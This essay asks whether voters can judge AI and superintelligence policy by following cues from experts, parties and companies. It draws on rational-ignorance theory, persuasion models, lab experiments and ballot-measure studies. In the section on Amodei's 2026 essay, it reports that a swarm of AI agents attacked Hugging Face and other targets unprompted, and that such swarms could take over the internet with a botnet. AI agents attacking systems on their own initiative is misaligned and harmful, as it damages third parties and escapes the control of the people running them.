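# Can the Public Judge AI by Following Trusted Cues?

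## What is an information shortcut, and what counts as a competent judgment?

Most people who vote on a public question, or answer a pollster about it, have never studied it in depth. Political scientists have argued since the 1950s over whether such people can still choose well by following parties, scientists and organisations they trust. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a new case for this debate. Several companies say they want to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks, and some people think the public should have to agree first. The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, reproduced in thezvi's blog post *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, calls for a ban until there is both broad scientific agreement on safety and "strong public buy-in".

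An obvious objection is that the public cannot understand what it would be agreeing to. *Statement on Superintelligence*, an entry in the web reference work You On AI Field Guide, equates buy-in with informed consent and describes present public knowledge of AI as far short of it. The entry is probably right about how little the public knows. But the usual reply is that people need only know whom to follow, much as they do when they hire a lawyer, and don't all have to learn machine learning.

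A cue is a signal from another person or group, such as an endorsement, that someone uses to form an opinion without studying the matter. A patient follows a cue when she takes a tablet because her doctor recommends it, without reading the trials. An information shortcut is any easily obtained piece of information, including a cue, that stands in for detailed knowledge. The price of petrol can serve as a shortcut for judging the state of the economy, but it is not a cue because nobody sends it as advice. A party cue is the position of a political party or its leader. Most political cues come from elites, which here means the politicians, experts, executives, journalists and organised groups whose public positions others can follow.

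The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a well-known cue about AI, says in one sentence that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Its organisers wanted to create common knowledge that a growing number of experts take such risks seriously. Someone who reads the names and starts to worry has learned who thinks an AI system might go wrong, but not how it might do so. *Reasons to sign a statement to ban superintelligence* openly tells prospective signatories that the statement it promotes is for "most people" and will not carry every nuance of their views.

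### Why most people do not study policy

The standard explanation comes from the economist Anthony Downs. Downs (1957), in *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*, treated political information as something that costs time and effort, and asked how much of it a rational person would acquire. His rule was the ordinary economic one: keep going as long as the next piece is likely to bring in more than it costs. For a voter, the return is whatever she gains by voting for the party that would really serve her best. But her vote produces that gain only if it decides the election. So even if an evening's reading were certain to turn a wrong vote into a right one, it would pay only if

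p × B > C,

where p is the chance that her vote is decisive, B is what the better party's victory would be worth to her, and C is the cost of the reading. Take some invented figures. If B is $10,000 and p is one in ten million, the left-hand side comes to a tenth of a cent. (The sum looks different for a voter who counts what everybody else would gain too, since B then grows with the population.)

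This is the theory of rational ignorance. Downs thought that voters pick up some "free" information from small talk, a newspaper at the barber's or the radio on the way to work, but that for most of them, seeking more is a waste of effort. Everyone would benefit from a well-informed electorate, but nobody has a reason to do their share of the work. In the book that followed the article, Downs concluded that an election among such voters "does not reflect the true consent of the governed" (quoted by the blogger DBx, 2017). That conclusion is a problem for anyone who hopes to get the public's consent to superintelligence.

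Downs also argued that because comparing rival parties on every issue would take an enormous amount of time, voters compare ideologies instead and treat each one as a sample of what the party would do. The sample stays informative because a party that dropped its ideology overnight would look unreliable and lose votes. The people who do become well informed, in his account, are those who enjoy politics, expect a very close election, or want to influence other voters or lobby the government. He argued that people who want to influence others pass on only the facts that favour their own side. That selection can mislead even if every fact is true. This makes steering possible wherever people rely on information that takes little effort to get. Steering here means moving public opinion by choosing which signals people receive, whether or not the signals are accurate.

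In Cato Unbound's *Ignorance Yes Rational No* (2013), the political theorist Jeffrey Friedman agreed that voters are ignorant but denied that their ignorance is rational. Most voters, he objected, do not know how little one vote counts, so they cannot have chosen ignorance on that basis. He pointed out that if weak incentives were the whole problem, raising the stakes would solve it. Some people believe the stakes of superintelligence could hardly be higher. On Downs's reasoning, even a huge benefit shrinks to almost nothing when multiplied by the chance that one vote decides the outcome. On Friedman's, voters may not notice that they need to learn anything, so they may not look for a reliable guide either. Neither account gives much reason to expect that high stakes will lead the public to study AI.

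It is widely accepted that people know little about politics. In *When Ignorance Isn't Bliss*, Somin (2004), a legal scholar who thinks voter ignorance is a reason for smaller government, scored answers to 31 factual questions in a large national survey from the 2000 US election. The average respondent got 14.4 right, and about a quarter did no better than guessing. Only 57 per cent knew that Al Gore was more liberal than George W. Bush. This matters for cues because a party label is of little use to someone who does not know roughly where the parties stand.

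### The case for shortcuts, and the case against

Optimists about voters accept figures of this kind but deny that they matter much. Samuel Popkin's *The Reasoning Voter* (1991) describes "low-information rationality". According to student notes on Wikisum (*Popkin*), he argues that people learn about politics as a by-product of daily life, as when homeowners find out about interest rates and shoppers about inflation. They also listen to opinion leaders who think as they do, and keep a running tally of how each party has performed. *Reasoning and Choice* (1991), by Paul Sniderman, Richard Brody and Philip Tetlock, argues that people can work out where political groups stand from which groups they like and dislike. Arthur Lupia, whose study of Californians voting on insurance reform became the optimists' standard evidence, then wrote *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998) with Mathew McCubbins. Its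 central claim, according to a summary from their university, UCSD (1998), is that a reasoned choice requires the ability to predict the consequences of one's actions, not full information. People take medicines without knowing every condition under which they are harmful, and buy houses knowing almost nothing about the neighbours.

Somin thinks that politics is a harder case than medicine. A client can often judge a professional by results, but a voter cannot easily tell which results came from the policy an activist recommended and which would have happened anyway. She also needs some knowledge of the issue to pick the right activists. Somin allows that she can infer from a party label what a candidate wants to do, but not what would happen if the candidate did it. Superintelligence makes the problem worse because, if the pessimists are right, the result that discredits a bad adviser might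 come too late to help.

Scholars also disagree about how to measure voter competence. Lupia, in *How Elitism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence*, argued that scholars base their "political knowledge" questions on their own view of what matters, so a poor score is weak evidence that a voter cannot do what democracy requires. The economist Bryan Caplan replied in 2006 with *How Egalitarianism Undermines the Study of Voter Competence*. He granted that people score better when researchers pay them or give them more time, but answered that real voters get no such payment and have had their whole lives to think. His better argument draws on work by Scott Althaus and others, who found that people with similar backgrounds but different levels of political knowledge want systematically different policies. If shortcuts were an adequate substitute for knowledge, that gap should close. The finding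 is a serious problem for the optimists, but it does not settle the matter, because people who follow politics closely may differ from their neighbours in ways that a survey of age, income and education does not pick up.

Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels go further in *Democracy for Realists* (2016), arguing that most voters choose the party that fits their social identity and then take on its opinions. If so, following a party cue is often an expression of loyalty rather than a way to save effort. The evidence has not settled this. According to a February 2026 abstract in the NOMIS Foundation's *Publications in Political Psychology*, the theory that party cues save people effort has not yet been decisively tested. In *Rethinking Citizen Competence* (2025), Klein and Porter argue that recent research, most of it on Americans, is considerably more favourable to ordinary citizens than critics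 suppose.

### Two standards of competence

This disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about what "competent" means. In *Pathologies of Studying Public Opinion, Political Communication, and Democratic Responsiveness*, Druckman (2013) criticised how researchers commonly define a good-quality opinion. It helps to distinguish two definitions.

Under the emulation standard, a poorly informed person chooses competently if she makes the choice she would have made if well informed. *Voting Correctly* (Lau and Redlawsk, 1997) proposed such a measure for elections and reported from experiments that people vote "correctly" most of the time. A later paper by Lau, Andersen and Redlawsk, *An Exploration of Correct Voting in Recent U.S. Presidential Elections*, describes a correct vote as one in line with the voter's own values and priorities. Researchers can therefore apply the standard without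 deciding which party deserves to win.

How much a voter needs to know depends on what she cares about. In a discussion on Econlib (2009), commenter Nathan Smith imagined one voter for whom opposition to abortion outweighs everything else, and another who mildly favours abortion rights and weighs them among many issues. The first needs to know only the candidates' positions on abortion and can ignore economics, while the second needs to know much more.

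By the accuracy standard, a person judges competently if her belief about a matter of fact is correct or well calibrated. She is well calibrated if, for example, about 70 per cent of the things to which she gives a 70 per cent chance turn out to be true. Following a cue can lead even politically interested people to fail this standard. In *Heuristics Behaving Badly*, Dancey and Sheagley (2013) examined what Americans in a 2006 survey knew about their senators' positions on seven prominent votes. Politically interested people were the most likely to know a senator's position when the senator had voted with the party, but also the most likely to get it wrong when the senator had broken with the party. They knew enough to apply the party cue but not enough to recognise the exceptions. They may still have voted well, since someone can be wrong about one roll call and still back the senator she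 would have backed had she known the full record.

The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a voter is deciding whether the law should, for now, forbid anyone to build superintelligence. Let G be how good she thinks it would be if the project went well, L how bad if it ended in catastrophe, and p the chance of catastrophe. If leaving superintelligence unbuilt counts as zero, then building it is worth the risk to her only when (1 − p)G is greater than pL, which means p must be smaller than G/(G + L). This fraction is her threshold, and it depends entirely on her values.

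Suppose that p is 5 per cent on the best available evidence (an illustrative figure), and that the voter considers catastrophe 99 times as bad as success would be good. Her threshold for supporting the ban is then 1 per cent. She follows an organisation that weighs catastrophe against success as she does, and she supports the ban because the organisation does. Its leaflets lead her to believe that the chance of catastrophe is 50 per cent. She fails the accuracy standard because her estimate is ten times too high, but she meets the emulation standard because she would also have supported the ban if she had known the risk was 5 per cent.

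Her neighbour reads the same leaflets and comes to the same false belief, but he considers catastrophe only four times as bad as success would be good, which puts his threshold at 20 per cent. He supports the ban, though he would have opposed it if he had been well informed, so he fails both standards. A false belief doesn't change a voter's choice if it falls on the same side of the threshold as the truth. A voter with the woman's values could also correctly put the chance of catastrophe at 5 per cent and still oppose the ban on her party's advice, because she never learned what it would forbid.

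Nobody can yet check a belief about p, because nobody has built superintelligence. Researchers can check more modest beliefs today, such as what a bill contains, what existing systems have done, or how many experts hold a given view. A consensus message is a statement telling people what share of the relevant experts agree on a claim, so it bears on the last kind of belief.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

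In the arithmetic above, p belongs to the factual part of the question, and G and L belong to the part about values. Real questions about AI nearly always contain both. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, an essay prompted by the Statement on Superintelligence, suggests that some risk in building superintelligence might be acceptable if it were to benefit all humanity. How large the risk is and whether the benefits would reach everybody are matters for evidence, but no experiment could establish how much risk would be acceptable in exchange.

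A cue that is reliable on one part of a judgment can be worthless on the other. The doctor knows how often a drug causes dizziness, but the patient knows whether she would rather be dizzy or in pain. Likewise, an AI researcher may be a good guide to whether engineers can control a powerful system, but training neural networks doesn't teach anyone how much of other people's safety to risk for faster medical progress. A church or trade union that shares a voter's outlook may be an excellent guide to how she would weigh safety against medical progress, yet have no idea whether the control methods work. Somin's complaint about party labels is a version of this point, since voters mostly learn from a label what a politician wants. The signatories of the one-sentence statement on extinction vouch for a danger and also say how high it should rank among the world's priorities. A reader could reasonably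 trust them on the danger and make up her own mind about the priority.

Well-informed people also disagree about the facts. Somin, despite his pessimism, accepts that where they clearly disagree about a policy's effects, a voter's support or opposition is not in itself a sign of ignorance. Under the emulation standard, "the choice she would have made when well informed" may therefore not be a single choice, since she might favour the ban after hearing one expert and oppose it after hearing another. Expert estimates of 5 and 50 per cent would lead the woman with the 1 per cent threshold to the same choice, but estimates of 5 per cent and one in a thousand would not.

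## When can an uninformed person learn from someone else's advice?

A voter who hears one expert put the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent and another at 0.1 per cent cannot check either figure, but she may still be able to judge the experts. Lupia and McCubbins built the theory of *The Democratic Dilemma* on that possibility. They asked what a listener must believe about a speaker for his advice to persuade her, and what must be true of him for the advice to help her.

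### What the listener has to believe

The model, which Lupia later set out in lecture slides, has two players, a listener and a speaker. The listener must choose between a new measure and current law, and does not know which is better for her. The speaker tells her that the measure is "better" or "worse". He may not know the answer, he is free to lie, and her choice affects him too. The listener starts with three probabilities: b, that the measure is better for her; c, that she and the speaker have common interests; and k, that he knows which option is better for her.

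A speaker who knows the answer and shares the listener's interests tells the truth, since he gains when she chooses well. If their interests conflict, he lies, since whatever helps her hurts him. Suppose she is sure that he knows the answer, and thinks the measure is as likely to be good for her as bad. When he says "better", the chance that he is right is c, the chance that he is on her side. If the stakes are equal either way, she can expect to gain from following him only if c is above 0.5. Lupia proves that this limit holds throughout the basic model: unless c is above 0.5, there is no stable pattern in which the speaker says something informative and the listener believes it. The chance that he knows the answer, k, only has to be above zero. So a listener with no leaning of her own can learn a little from someone who probably knows nothing, but she can't learn from even a leading expert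 if she thinks he is more likely than not to be against her.

An uninformed person could benefit for a while by doing the opposite of what an opponent advised, though the opponent would soon notice and change his advice. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes a related effect in a model of rational choice, in which negative information about a candidate can strengthen a voter's good opinion of him.

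Her initial confidence also matters. If she starts out 90 per cent confident that the measure is good, and a knowledgeable speaker with a c of 0.8 says "worse", her confidence should fall to 69 per cent, so she learns something but still votes the same way.

Lupia and McCubbins then added three outside forces that can partly substitute for shared interests. The first is a penalty for lying. The second is verification, which means that with some probability v, the listener hears the truth whatever the speaker says. If c is only 0.3 but v is 0.5, she hears the truth 65 per cent of the time, which makes listening worthwhile. The third is a cost of speaking. Someone who visibly spends money or effort on getting his message across shows that the outcome matters to him, though not that he wants what she wants.

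Persuasion depends on what the listener believes about the speaker, so a swindler can persuade her by seeming knowledgeable and friendly. For his advice to enlighten her, so that she meets the emulation standard, those beliefs must also be correct, unless she already knew enough to do without him. Misplaced distrust is also harmful, since a voter who mistakes an honest expert for an enemy learns nothing from him.

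### Coin tosses in the laboratory

To test the theory, Lupia and McCubbins had subjects play a voter and an adviser. The voter predicted the result of a coin toss she could not see and earned $1 for each correct prediction. Before she predicted, the adviser told her "heads" or "tails". Hidden die rolls determined whether he knew how the coin had landed and whether he earned money when she was right or when she was wrong. The experimenters varied how much the voter knew about the adviser's knowledge and incentives. In some trials they also fined him for lying, charged him for speaking, or added a chance that she would learn the true result whatever he said.

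A voter without advice can expect to be right half the time. Let the odds be, for illustration, that four faces of the die put the adviser on her side and two put him against her. If she knows these odds, she should follow a knowledgeable adviser every time, and she will be right two times in three. On the other throws, she will believe him and lose her dollar. Lupia and McCubbins therefore distinguished three kinds of trial: those where they expected both persuasion and a reasoned choice, those where they expected only persuasion, and those where they expected neither. They predicted that a fine would help only if it was large enough, and a check only if it was likely enough. According to student notes on Wikisum, the results confirmed all their hypotheses.

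Caplan objected that real voters earn nothing for a right answer. A survey experiment by Lupia and McCubbins was closer to ordinary politics. They asked 1,464 Americans whether spending money to build more prisons was a good idea. One fifth heard no endorsement. The rest heard that a talk show host, either the conservative Rush Limbaugh or the liberal Phil Donahue, supported or opposed the spending. Respondents then rated how much the host knew about the issue and how often they agreed with him. Lupia concluded that these two perceptions explain whom people follow, and that shared ideology matters because it influences them. This evidence is weaker than the coin-toss evidence because the experimenters randomized what people heard but not what they thought of the host, and asked about him only after asking about prisons. Some respondents may have credited him with knowledge because he had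 just agreed with them.

Later experiments focused more on incentives. In *When Do Simple Cues Make Citizens Smart?*, Boudreau (2007) paid 450 undergraduates to solve mathematics problems and, in some conditions, let them hear an endorser's statement about the answer. These conditions included a $15 penalty for lying and a 100 per cent chance of verification. The statement helped both sophisticated and unsophisticated subjects when the endorser's incentives were clear, but did not help consistently when they were less clear. She also found that competition between two experts did not by itself make both of them truthful. *When Does Expert Testimony Improve Jurors' Decisions?* reports that rival experts became more useful when they faced a penalty or a threat of verification, or could exchange reasons, and that small penalties could work as well as large ones. In a televised debate, an AI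 executive and a critic can exchange reasons, but they usually face no penalty for lying.

### What a biased source is worth

The untrustworthy speaker in the coin-toss model says whatever will mislead. A more familiar figure in public debate is the advocate who says the same thing whatever the facts are. Suppose again that a voter thinks a measure is equally likely to be good or bad for her. With probability p, an informed speaker shares her interests and tells the truth. Otherwise, he always says "bad".

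Take 100 such measures, 50 good and 50 bad, and let p be 0.8. Speakers of both kinds call the 50 bad ones "bad". Of the 50 good ones, honest speakers call 40 "good" and biased speakers call 10 "bad". So the voter hears "bad" 60 times, and in 10 of those cases the measure is good. After "bad", then, the chance that it is good is 10 in 60, or about 17 per cent. In general it is

(1 − p)/(2 − p).

If p is only 0.2, the answer is 44 per cent, slightly below the 50 per cent she started with. But hearing "good" makes her certain at either value of p, because only an honest speaker says it.

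Applying the argument of Calvert's (1985) *The value of biased information* to foreign policy, Myers (1998) argued in *When biased advice is a good thing* that an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can alert a leader to the dangers of a policy in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. A president learns much more when a hawk advises against an attack than when the hawk advises one. Calvert also showed that a rational person may sometimes do best to consult people who already lean her way. If only strong evidence would change her mind, she has no use for a neutral adviser who says "no" on slight evidence, whereas an adviser who shares her leaning says "no" only when the evidence is strong.

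All of this assumes that the biased speaker never says "good". Suppose instead that, for reasons of his own, he says it a quarter of the time, whether or not the measure is good. With p at 0.2, the voter hears "good" 30 times in 100, and the measure is good in 20 of those cases, so hearing it raises her confidence from 50 to only 67 per cent. How much she should trust an apparent admission therefore depends on how often a biased speaker would make it regardless of the truth.

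### Who speaks about AI, and what keeps them honest

The heads of AI laboratories have relevant knowledge, since they see systems that nobody outside has used, but their interests make their advice harder to trust. A company that profits from a new model may accept more risk to other people than those people would accept for themselves. A penalty for lying would not solve this, because a company can mislead by leaving things out. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes the head of Anthropic acknowledging of its long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

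Academic scientists often have less to gain from a product's success, but also less access to the newest systems. Other scientists can verify their published results, though this works better for experiments than for forecasts, and the experts disagree among themselves. A campaign group states its aims openly, so a voter can tell whether she shares them. But its verdicts are predictable. A group founded to stop superintelligence will find almost any new model alarming, so a voter would learn more if it endorsed a company's safety plan. Politicians usually know less about the technology than any of these speakers. Elections give them some reason to care what voters want, though AI companies' political spending may counteract this.

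*The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader choosing between an adviser who is on her side but less informed and one who is better informed but more biased. In the model, she should sometimes drop the friendly adviser because this keeps the expert truthful. If the expert's bias grows further, she should drop him instead. A voter can't stop anyone from giving advice, so she can only decide how much weight to give each person.

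According to Wikisum, Lupia and McCubbins pointed out that people can also learn from an opponent by watching him address his own side, as a Democrat might learn from Limbaugh talking to Republicans. A voter can likewise learn from what an AI company tells its investors, because the law punishes companies for deceiving them. But John Coffee, a securities lawyer at Columbia, said in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosing risks before a share sale limits a company's liability for fraud if disaster strikes. Companies therefore have a reason to list every danger they can think of, so a voter can learn little from the list's length.

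### Did Amodei speak against his own interest?

A September 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looks like Calvert's case. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which AI models become more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to help build its own successors, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and other targets without anyone asking them to. He proposed outside evaluators working within each leading company, limits on the pace of progress agreed among democratic countries, and later some coordination with authoritarian governments. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too, and that Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right".

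These men were asking for slower AI even though they make money from faster AI. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and according to Hindustan Times, its underwriters might cut the valuation or postpone the sale. PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026) quotes the Democratic politician Rahm Emanuel's claim that no industry had ever asked for regulation, and counters that nineteenth-century railroads used federal rules to guarantee their profits. The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation, and The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* cites his theory as one reason to doubt Amodei.

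Critics who suspect Amodei's motives disagree with one another. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that onerous rules would crush new companies while established ones could afford them. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, adds that alarm helps Anthropic against rivals whose models anyone can download. But The Tribune's *Is Amodei's call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the concern that the proposals are too soft and may be an attempt to head off stricter government rules. If critics can explain a call for either heavy or light rules as self-interest, their explanations show only that an executive could have selfish reasons for making the call, not that those reasons produced it. That possibility is enough to keep the voter from treating "good" as settling the matter.

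Amodei himself offers some support for them. He writes that a coordinated slowdown would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all the rivals slow down together, the leaders keep their lead, so Anthropic gives up much less by asking for this than by slowing down alone. A reputation for caution evidently has commercial value too, since he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that customers sometimes respond in the same way.

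Part of the message was expected. Amodei had asked the Senate for regulation in 2023, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported in June that he wanted mandatory testing. In September he changed his view of slowing down, which he says made little sense in 2023. Ball calls this "a real reversal", and a voter can learn more from it than from another request for testing. She can learn less from Musk's reply, because he had already joined a call for a pause in 2023. He may also have had something to gain. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are so far ahead that others will struggle to catch them, and a company that is behind might welcome a slower race. Altman said that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because of the safety situation. This was less of a sacrifice than it sounds, because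 OpenAI had already indicated, according to Hindustan Times, that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027.

Actions can be better evidence than words. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) quotes a post in which Amodei says that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, by at least six weeks to improve the next model's security and alignment (how reliably it does what people intend). A company that cared only about winning would be unlikely to give up six weeks for that. But outsiders mostly have to take Anthropic's word for the delay and the reason. The share sale went ahead in November at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, so the warnings did not prevent the company's listing.

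The September call is modest evidence that slowing down would be wise, closer to the 67 per cent case than to certainty. Even if Amodei is completely sincere, that shows only what he believes. His testimony is even weaker evidence on whether to ban superintelligence. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", which a voter would expect the head of an AI company to say whether or not it is true.

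### Which claims can anyone check in time?

A penalty deters a false statement only if its size, multiplied by the chance that someone exposes the falsehood in time, is larger than what the speaker gains. For claims about a company's present conduct, that chance could be high. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei saying that embedded evaluators could check whether a company follows the practices it claims to follow. For instance, they could look into a six-week delay. But voters would then have to trust the evaluators. The American Conservative objects that METR, a research organisation Amodei names as a possible evaluator, has received money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. The magazine also objects that Anthropic is paying another evaluator,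 Accenture, $1 billion over five years.

Claims about how fast AI is improving itself are much harder to check from outside. The New Indian Express compares them with nuclear tests. The 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, which other countries could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which they could not. From outside, a data centre looks the same whether its AI is training a successor or answering users' questions.

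To be testable, a forecast needs a date and a result that would count against it. Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's could be capable of taking over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. That sets a deadline of September 2027, but "could be capable" is hard to disprove. If no botnet appears, he can reply that the precautions worked. Controlled tests of what such agents can do would be a fairer check than waiting for an attack.

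Critics can also judge a forecast unfairly, by faulting it over something it didn't predict. The Blaze's *America doesn't need Dario Amodei's permission to build* (2026) criticizes Amodei because OpenAI, where he was research director, withheld the full version of GPT-2 in 2019, and the model "didn't destroy civilization". But the article itself reports that the company feared fake news, impersonation and spam.

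Bad forecasts of extinction are the hardest to punish. The Tribune mentions an engineer who resigned from Anthropic and who puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by the end of the decade at more than 10 per cent. If humanity survived the decade, that would barely favour a forecaster who had said one in a thousand over one who had said 10 per cent, because the first gave survival a probability of 0.999 and the second gave it 0.9. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to score the forecasts. A voter deciding which of the two to trust would do better to compare their records on forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

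## Have shortcuts let uninformed voters choose like informed ones?

In their laboratory, Lupia and McCubbins controlled what an adviser knew and whom he wanted to help. Nobody controls those things in a real election, so evidence from elections is harder to interpret. The best-known evidence comes from California, where five rival car insurance measures were on the November 1988 ballot.

### Five ways to reform car insurance

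Premiums were high and rising fast, and the state legislature was deadlocked. Proposition 104 would have introduced no-fault insurance, under which injured drivers claim from their own insurers whoever caused the crash. Propositions 101, 104 and 106 would have limited the share of a payout that lawyers could take. Propositions 100 and 103 both included discounts for good drivers. Proposition 103, which the consumer advocate Ralph Nader backed, also banned redlining, the practice of charging people more because of where they live.

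The insurance industry spent more than $65 million on the campaign, trial lawyers $15 million and consumer activists $2 million. Some of the insurers' money went through organisations that looked like consumer groups. Voters passed only one of the five measures, Proposition 103. They could not rely on a party cue because none of the measures was aligned with either major party.

Lupia (1994), in *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, used an exit poll to study how voters had decided on ballot propositions. He asked them four questions of the form "Which of these propositions would do this?" and recorded whether they knew the insurance industry's position on each measure. He could then compare three groups: voters who did well on the questions and knew the industry's position, voters who did badly but knew it, and voters who did badly and didn't know it.

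On Proposition 103, low scorers who knew the industry's position voted yes at a rate within one percentage point of that of high scorers who knew it. The rate among low scorers who did not know it differed from that of the same high scorers by 49 points. The pattern on the other measures was the same but weaker. Lupia concluded that a widely available shortcut had allowed badly informed voters to vote as relatively well-informed ones did, which is what the emulation standard requires.

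He had already worked out why this might happen in his doctoral thesis, *The effect of political information on direct democracy strategies and outcomes* (Lupia, 1991). In the thesis, voters choose between current law and a proposed alternative without being sure what the alternative would do. For example, on a scale from 0 to 10 for how strictly the state regulates insurers, current law might be at 3 while a driver would like it at 6, so any measure between 3 and 9 is an improvement for her. She can't tell from the text where the measure would land, but she knows that insurers want as little regulation as possible. If they support it, it must lie below 3, and she should vote no. If they oppose it, it must lie above 3, and she should probably vote yes.

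She could still be wrong in the second case, because a measure at 10 would be further from what she wants than current law is. She can infer the direction of the change from the industry's opposition, but not its size. Lupia showed that even rational voters can vote for the outcome they like least when they have no credible cues. He concluded that well-funded interests can exploit this.

### A flaw in the scoring

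The near-perfect match in Lupia's results is partly due to how he scored the questions. Voters could earn 20 points, one for each measure they correctly ticked and one for each they correctly left unticked, and he counted anyone with 10 or more as highly knowledgeable. A voter who skipped a question therefore earned points for all the measures she was right not to tick, but one who admitted that she didn't know earned nothing for that question. Someone who skipped all four questions would have scored 13. Someone who ticked one wrong measure on every question would have scored 9, and a single lucky guess would have made her count as highly knowledgeable.

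A later re-analysis of the original data found that about 3 per cent of respondents had received points for questions they skipped. Guessing was the bigger problem, because more than half of the simulated voters who guessed within reason were classed as highly knowledgeable, compared with 71 per cent of the real voters. If many people in the highly knowledgeable group knew very little, it is less surprising that low scorers voted like its members.

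The re-analysis then rescored the answers, adding a point for each correct tick, subtracting one for each wrong tick and ignoring blanks. With the threshold for being knowledgeable set at two points, about half the real voters qualified, but a guesser had only a 5 per cent chance of reaching it. The table gives the gap, in percentage points, between low scorers and the high scorers who knew the industry's position.

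| Measure | Knew the industry's position (Lupia's scoring) | Did not know it (Lupia's scoring) | Knew it (corrected scoring) | Did not know it (corrected scoring) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 100 | 0.5 | 27.8 | 8.4 | 31.5 |
| Proposition 101 | 2.4 | 7.7 | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Proposition 103 | 0.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 35.8 |
| Proposition 104 | 0.0 | 17.8 | 6.4 | 17.8 |
| Proposition 106 | 2.0 | 34.8 | 8.4 | 35.2 |

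So the match is no longer nearly perfect, but low scorers who knew where insurers stood still voted much more like the knowledgeable than low scorers who didn't. High scorers who didn't know the insurers' position were 8 to 29 points away from the knowledgeable, and on every ballot measure they were further away than low scorers who did know it. In this election, at least, knowing where insurers stood mattered more than being able to say what each measure did.

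A second problem, which rescoring cannot fix, is that the questions covered what the measures contained. A voter can know that Proposition 104 meant no-fault insurance without knowing how it would affect her premiums. Lupia later criticized other scholars for choosing their knowledge questions badly, and his own questions are open to the same criticism.

The exit poll also compared self-selected groups. Because insurers had disguised some of their spending, voters who knew the insurers' position had probably paid more attention to the campaign or been angrier with insurers from the start. These voters tended to vote against whatever the industry wanted. High and low scorers may have voted alike because both disliked insurance companies, without either having worked out which measure would serve them best. In 1988 that dislike may have been a decent guide anyway, since cutting drivers' premiums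 reduced what insurers collected.

### Did the cue serve what voters wanted?

Lupia's comparison shows that two groups voted alike, but not that either group voted for what it wanted. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins tried to fill that gap by studying Proposition 7, a 2008 California ballot measure. It would have required utilities to generate half of their electricity from renewable sources by 2025. The electricity companies spent almost $30 million campaigning against it. Peter Sperling, heir to a private university fortune, funded a campaign of almost $10 million in its favour.

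Student interviewers approached every second voter leaving 13 polling places in San Diego, and 1,002 people took part. The interviewers first asked whether voters favoured a substantial increase in renewable power even if it meant higher electricity rates. About eight minutes later, they asked how they had voted on Proposition 7. They also checked whether voters knew about the 50 per cent target and the lack of any limit on increases in bills, and finally asked where the electricity companies stood. Burnett and colleagues counted a vote as reasoned if it matched the voter's answer to the first question.

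Voters who knew the companies' position did about as well as voters who knew the facts, as Lupia would have predicted. But so did voters who knew neither. More than a third of voters could not answer any of the three knowledge questions, and they were no more likely than the rest to vote against their own stated preference. Across the whole sample, 26 per cent voted against their stated preference.

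This counts against Lupia's theory, though perhaps less than it seems to. Only 2.4 per cent of voters answered all three questions correctly, about 17 of the 717 people in the main analysis, so the study could easily have missed a real difference. Among supporters of renewable energy, the estimated probability of a matching vote was 62 per cent for those who knew all three things and 36 per cent for those who knew both facts but not the companies' position, and the researchers could not rule out that this gap was due to chance. They also point out that people may have used a cue during the campaign and forgotten it by polling day. The ballot also stated the 50 per cent target, so a voter who had ignored the campaign could have read it in the booth and compared it with what she wanted.

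The mismatches were mostly no votes. Of those who favoured renewable energy, 36 per cent voted no, while only 12.5 per cent of those who did not favour it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues take this as support for Shaun Bowler and Todd Donovan's idea of the "defensive no", that people reject complicated measures to be on the safe side.

Alternatively, some supporters of renewable energy may have had good reasons to dislike this particular law. More educated and politically knowledgeable voters tended to oppose it, which fits both explanations. If the law was a poor way to get renewable power, then the supporters who voted yes made the mistake, and the researchers counted their votes as reasoned. Similarly, someone who wants safer AI can vote against a safety measure without contradicting herself if she thinks it would not work. Researchers who asked only whether she wanted safer AI would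 misjudge her vote.

Sara Hobolt's *Taking Cues on Europe?* (2007), a study of Norway's 1994 referendum on joining the European Union, is more encouraging. She found that party endorsements could help people with limited information vote in line with their own views on European integration. Norwegians had already voted on membership in 1972, which gave them two decades to learn where the parties stood.

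### Elections where everyone gets the cue

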